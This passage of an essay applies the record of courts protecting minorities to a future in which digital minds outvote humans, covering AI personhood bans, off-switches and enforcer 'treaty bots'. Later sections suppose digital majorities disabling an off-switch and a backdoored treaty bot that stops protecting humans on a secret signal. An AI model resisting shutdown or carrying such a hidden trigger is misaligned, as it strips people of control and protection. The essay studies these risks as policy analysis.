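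They also noticed that the three rights that worked belong to organised groups. Unions, parties and churches can protest, lobby and sue on their own behalf. In South Africa, the government carried out a 2002 ruling on HIV drugs after a large patients' movement kept up the pressure, but it never fully carried out an earlier ruling on housing, which had no such movement behind it. This supports Ackerman's view that a close-knit minority has an advantage over a scattered one, even in court.

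### Judges and their own communities

Judges may also side with the majority because they belong to it. This is hard to study in most countries because few minority judges reach the highest court. Bosnia and Herzegovina is an exception because, after the war of the 1990s, its Constitutional Court had two judges from each of the three main communities (Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats) and three from abroad.

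*Judicial Impartiality and Independence in Divided Societies* (2016) analysed 190 votes cast by individual judges from 1997 to 2013 in divided decisions on constitutional challenges by politicians. Judges found a violation in 72 percent of votes when a challenger came from their own community and in 23 percent when none did. After the researchers allowed for the judges' party ties, the type of law and other factors, the estimated probability of a judge finding a violation was 0.84 when judge and challenger shared a community and 0.20 when they did not.

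The first judges served five-year terms, and later ones could stay until the age of 70. Hamilton would have expected the later judges to favor their own communities less, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. If anything, judges sided with their own community more the longer they served. Secure tenure protects judges from outside pressure, but these judges seem to have been acting on their own convictions.

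The sample consists of the cases most likely to split the judges. About two-thirds of the decisions in such challenges were unanimous. The researchers could not test ordinary appeals by private citizens. They also could not tell whether the judges favoured their own people or simply shared their politics, since most Serbs, for example, wanted a weaker central state.

On the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina, a community with two of the nine seats needed three votes from outside it to win. Including unanimous decisions, Serb politicians won 6 of their 31 challenges. Bosniak politicians, whose views the foreign judges shared more often, won 15 of 29.

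## What the record implies for humans outnumbered by digital minds

All of these disputes were between humans, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a future majority of digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the two researchers, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that machines could one day have conscious experiences and make their own decisions, and that people could copy such minds as easily as other software. If these minds also gained equal political rights, humans could become a lasting minority within a single lifetime.

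### How humans could lose their majority

Human electorates grow slowly because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age, whereas a copied digital mind would be mature at once. Shulman and Bostrom expect that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until hardware or some other resource ran short, compressing centuries of population change into part of a human lifetime.

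Digital minds would probably also cost less to keep alive. If a government paid the same basic income to every human and digital mind, each payment would shrink as the digital population grew, until a human could no longer live on it but a digital mind still could. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to political control, including control over such payments and the system of property rights.

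In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. This is awkward for John Hart Ely's theory that judges should keep elections fair and then accept most of the results, because with mass-produced voters, even a fair election could give power to whoever had paid for the most hardware.

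Bostrom and Shulman are also concerned about speed. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than humans, so their politics might move faster too. They point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often in digital time as they historically have in human time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. At 100 times the usual speed, an upheaval that used to come once a century would come every year. Bostrom and Shulman infer that humans would need extremely stable peace and economic protections.

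They describe their propositions as tentative. Applying the history of courts to such a world is a further inference, and it depends on digital minds both existing and gaining the vote.

### How many digital minds there may be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. About eight billion people are alive today, so digital minds could rival humans in number by the middle of the century. But the estimate is very rough, and Shiller warns that a 95 percent confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude.

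He counts AI systems that have several observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence and the ability to learn. A system can qualify without being conscious, so the number with a moral claim could be much smaller than his totals, or zero.

It is also unclear what counts as one mind. In Shiller's median case, the largest group consists of personable consumer products, such as virtual friends and secretaries. A single model on one cluster of chips might act as a hundred virtual friends, and Shiller would count it as a hundred minds. The size of the digital majority would depend on whether an election official counted them as a hundred voters or one, and a court would probably have to review that decision.

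Shiller expects consumer demand, more than computing power, to limit the number of digital minds, because he assumes that people will build them to serve existing human needs. If digital minds could vote, political parties would have another reason to build them, so his figures might be too low.

### AI personhood in American law

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Corporations, for example, can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote. American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, and even if it did, they would not automatically gain the right to vote.

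Several states have acted to keep AI from becoming a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first bans on AI personhood to 2022 in Idaho, 2023 in North Dakota and 2024 in Utah. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds Tennessee and counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state had no ban in force by September. That month a Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed a law confirming that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

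AI systems had no legal rights for these laws to remove. AI Frontiers argues that the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. Legislators have thus taken the question away from the courts before a judge could rule in favour of a group without votes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending.

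In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run by itself. They fear that almost any rights for AI would gradually lead to human disempowerment, and they recommend laws that keep AI systems under human control.

A legislature can repeal the state bans by an ordinary vote, so they are a secure defence against a digital majority only while humans control the legislature. They may still help before humans lose that control, by keeping digital minds from becoming voters. AI Frontiers suggests that a targeted ban on AI voting would address the danger of a digital majority better than a ban on all legal status. A voting ban would last longer in a constitution than in a statute.

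### An illustration: 25 years at digital speed

The longest delay that Dahl found was about 25 years, in the dispute over child labour. As an illustration, suppose that digital minds held every elected office and that their politics, including elections, legislation and lawsuits, ran 100 times as fast as human politics:

25 years ÷ 100 = 0.25 years, or three months

A delay of 25 years could let many people live out much of their lives in safety, or give them time to emigrate. If digital minds made politics move 100 times faster, that delay would shrink to three months, which might not be long enough to sell a house. The five years that South African judges won for Coloured voters would become 18 days.

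The factor of 100 is an assumption. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans if they had enough hardware. If politics ran 1,000 times faster than human politics, the 25 years would become about nine days. But politics might speed up less than thought, since factories, roads and human witnesses would still be slow.

The calculation also assumes that the constitution lets politics speed up. If it instead fixed election dates by the calendar and reserved seats on the court for human judges, a 25-year delay would still take 25 years, but it would feel like 2,500 years to digital minds running 100 times faster than humans. Few majorities have had to wait even one generation for a major policy, so a digital majority would have a strong motive to change the rules. In the United States, it could begin by adding seats to the Supreme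 Court, which requires only an ordinary statute.

### Appointments and avoided cases

A digital majority could appoint loyal judges more reliably than any human coalition has. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to engineer and inspect an AI's motivations. A president who could do that with a digital candidate would be less likely to be surprised by the judge's rulings, as Woodrow Wilson was by Justice McReynolds's. The president might also fill several seats with copies of the same judge.

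Reserving some court seats for humans would help only a little, because the human judges would still need votes from judges outside their group, as a minority's judges do on Bosnia's constitutional court.

Life tenure could work in humans' favour because a digital judge need never die. If humans appointed sympathetic digital judges while they still controlled the government, those judges might never leave a vacancy for the new majority to fill. To get its way, the majority would then have to remove the judges, add seats or ignore their rulings. South Africa's National Party added seats to the country's highest court within three years of losing the first Coloured vote cases.

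Courts would probably also keep avoiding cases that are dangerous to them. If Hall and Ura are right that they do this because they fear retaliation, a court that feared a digital majority would have the same reason to turn human petitioners away. Even if the court agreed to hear them, human judges might take a year to decide the case. If digital minds ran a hundred times faster than humans, they would experience that year as a century, with the disputed policy in force throughout.

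A constitution could reduce this problem by requiring the court to hear any serious claim that the government had violated a human's rights, and to suspend the policy until it ruled. The government would then have to defend the policy in public, and the judges would have to explain their ruling. But this would not give the judges the courage to rule against the government, and the US Supreme Court upheld Korematsu's conviction after hearing his case.

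### Help from outside the majority

Brown v. Board of Education eventually changed Southern schools because the federal government could withhold money and enforce court orders. A digital majority within a single country might face similar pressure from abroad if human-led countries were strong enough to impose sanctions and willing to take refugees, but a digital majority that governed the whole world would not.

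Bostrom and Shulman give two reasons why outside pressure might weaken over time. Organisations of digital minds with a common goal could spread across many countries, so that no single government could do much about them. And a society that gained access to resources in space could outgrow other societies until they were powerless in a conflict with it.

Humans might keep some power of their own through an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law would permit a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems with fundamental rights, at least if it suspended a system and stored it so that others could restart it later. A working switch that humans controlled would protect them much better than a court order. But the argument relies on judges weighing rights against safety as American courts do now. A digital majority would eventually appoint the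 judges, and it could also try to disable the switch.

### Divisions within the majority

Digital minds need not agree with one another. Shulman and Bostrom expect some to differ more than a human mind differs from a cat's. These differences might keep them from uniting against humans, much as Madison hoped a large republic would hold too many groups for one unjust majority to form. If two parties of digital minds were closely matched, each might compete for human votes, and neither could easily punish a court for protecting humans.

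Copying could take this advantage away. If humans cast 2 percent of the votes and two digital parties cast 49 percent each, humans would decide the election. But either party could win without them by creating about 4 percent more supporters, which might be easier than granting any concession the humans wanted. Bostrom and Shulman note that some AIs could be copied to produce a population with identical motives. Limits on creating voters would therefore protect humans by slowing the growth of the digital majority and by keeping human votes worth competing for.

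### Fear of losing power

A digital majority would have little reason to want courts as insurance against defeat by humans, but its members might fear newer digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. They also think competition might push wages below what humans and obsolete digital minds need to survive.

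Older digital minds could therefore share an interest with humans in rules that protect anyone whose labour has lost its value. The alliance would not depend on sympathy, because the same rules would protect both groups. McCulloch v. Maryland protected the bank in a similar way, by letting the state tax the bank's land only as it taxed other landowners' land. Digital generations might also succeed one another quickly, so each would have reason to expect to need the protection soon.

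This may be the most promising of the political mechanisms, but it could fail. Older minds might prefer to upgrade themselves, or might not mind being replaced by successors with the same goals. They could also write a law that protected obsolete digital minds but not humans, much as South Africa's government in 1956 kept judicial protection only for the language rights that white voters cared about.

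### Whether property would protect humans

Humans would probably begin as a wealthy minority, since they own nearly everything now. That is a better position than most minorities in the historical record had, and courts have often sided with property owners. The legal historian James Ely called property the "guardian of every other right", as Urofsky (2013) recalls in *Introduction*, in an issue of the *Journal of Supreme Court History* on the subject. Ely also disputed the common view that judges in the late nineteenth century were obsessed with property, so they may have favored owners less than people often suppose.

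Even where judges favoured property owners, they could not resist political majorities indefinitely. American judges gave way over the New Deal and Indian judges over land reform, even though owners in both countries had allies among voters and legislators. If digital minds held nearly all the votes, human owners would need allies among the digital minds.

Humans would be more likely to find allies among digital minds if those minds owned property too. AI Frontiers cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. These rights might also help humans later, because digital owners would want courts to enforce the same rules that protected human owners. Hoel and Aguirre consider such rights dangerous, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that a powerful AI could use them to gain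 wealth and political influence to everyone else's detriment. Even with shared rules, the majority could tax something that only humans needed, such as farmland.

The amount at stake matters as well. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources:

| Share for digital minds | Share for humans | How good it is for total well-being | How good it is for humans |
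|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Far from the best | The best |
| 100% | None | The best | The worst |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps over 90% as good as the best |

The last option can satisfy both sides if, as Bostrom and Shulman expect, digital minds create so much wealth that even a tiny share would make humans very rich. The majority would also gain little by taking humans' property. Courts have had more success with rulings that left a majority's main aim intact, and a claim to 0.01 percent would fit that pattern. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman consider several minimum shares for humanity, including control of a tenth of accessible resources and wealth. That share is a thousand times as large and would be much harder to defend against a majority that wanted it. They consider the case for it weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone a very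 good life.

The compromise requires little sacrifice only once the economy has grown enormously. Before then, humans and digital minds might compete for the same land and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, and say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce. The most dangerous period for humans might therefore come after they had lost their majority but before there was plenty for everyone.

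### Machines that enforce minority rights

Hamilton thought courts were safe because they had "neither force nor will". Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", which would have both. These would be AI systems designed to uphold a treaty, constitution or law, such as a guarantee of minority rights. Exact copying could keep a treaty bot's commitments unchanged indefinitely. The bot would leave no vacancy for the majority to fill, and it would not fear retaliation unless somebody had built it to.

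Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. People would align an AGI so that it understood a constitution and aimed to enforce it, then give it the power to do so. In theory, this would remove most of the reasons judges give in to majorities.

The main difficulty is verifying that a treaty bot will do what it is supposed to. Humans and digital minds that distrusted each other could build it together and make its workings clear to both sides. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that this fails if one side can build in a "Trojan horse", a function or weakness that the other cannot detect. If the digital minds were more capable, humans would be the likely victims. For instance, the bot might protect humans for years, then stop when it received a secret signal.

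They suggest reversing the roles, so that the less capable side designs the treaty bot and the more capable side inspects it. Humans would know that nobody had hidden anything in the design, and the digital minds could use their greater skill to check it. This fails if humans cannot design a good enough system, and many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence. The inspectors might also find a flaw that humans had missed, approve the design anyway, and exploit the flaw later.

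Humans could try to build the enforcer before digital minds became more capable than humans. They would then need to trust only its human developers, which Bostrom and Shulman think is easier than trusting a rival. But the enforcer would bind digital minds that had never agreed to it, and it might preserve its makers' mistakes. Their paper advises against making many permanent choices early and notes that treaty bots could enforce tyranny as firmly as minority rights. A machine built in 1857 to enforce Chief Justice Taney's reading of the Constitution forever would have stopped Congress from banning slavery in the territories in 1862.

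*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, argues that constitutions restrain power by dividing it and deterring its abuse. A single treaty bot strong enough to defeat the majority would hold undivided power. Several independent ones could check each other, though copies of the same system might share the same flaw.

### A majority built to care

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve humans' rights. These minds would uphold those rights and design later generations to do the same. Their proposal fits the historical record better than relying on judges to defy a hostile majority. Judges would have political leaders' support, as South Africa's did in the same-sex marriage case, and would mostly have to correct officials who ignored humans' rights.

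But the protection would depend on each generation passing the commitment on. If dropping it gave a small group an economic advantage, for instance because the group no longer set aside land for humans, that group could outgrow the rest. Judges could do little about this if the group came to control judicial appointments.

Designing digital minds to respect humans also raises a moral objection, because many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to revere their ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the cases differ. Whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and good design might let it respect humans without inner conflict. These are reasonable replies to the worry that the minds would be unhappy, but they do less to show that the arrangement would be fair. In their later paper, Shulman and Bostrom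 say that consent may not be enough to protect an AI's interests when somebody has engineered it to consent.

### When protecting humans would wrong the majority

Constitutional protection for a minority can be unjust to everyone else. Slaveholders and white South Africans were minorities whom the law protected at the expense of people with less power. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

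It would not if digital minds had no moral claims. Wright argues in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* that even a conscious machine would deserve constitutional rights only if it had interests of its own, including some it had adopted for itself. Hoel and Aguirre think today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood even if they were. But a digital majority might consist of very different systems. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

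Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking, if digital minds have moral claims, whether people would accept the same rule for humans in a similar position. They argue that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This need not mean giving every copy a full vote. If humans could clone themselves instantly, societies would probably stop rich people from using clones to win elections, perhaps by making each person share a single vote with their copies.

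That rule is fair to the person who makes the copies, but less obviously fair to the copies. One of a thousand copies might live for decades and form its own opinions, yet still have only a thousandth of a vote. Limiting how many copies people could make would avoid this problem, at least for minds that did not yet exist.

The same test supports protections that any outnumbered group could reasonably ask for, such as safety, fair trials and enough resources to live on. A permanent human veto over all legislation would be much harder to justify if digital minds were the moral equals of humans, because it would let a small minority govern everyone else for its own benefit. These are inferences from Shulman and Bostrom's test. Shulman and Bostrom are more willing to defend some human privileges as a practical compromise than the test alone might suggest.

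Property is the hardest case, because humans might own many of the digital minds. A numerical majority can still be the weaker side, as slaves were in South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860. If digital minds had moral claims but remained property, a court that protected their owners would be doing what the Supreme Court did for slaveholders in Dred Scott. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. A constitution that guaranteed humans' property rights would have to exclude ownership of such minds, even if they were the most valuable things humans had.

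An off-switch would need limits for similar reasons. Alexander and Simon propose regular safety reviews and argue that the law would more readily allow suspension than deletion. Suspending a particular system after a hearing would resemble detaining a dangerous suspect, but doing so to every digital mind because some had proved dangerous would repeat the army's reasoning about Japanese Americans in 1942.
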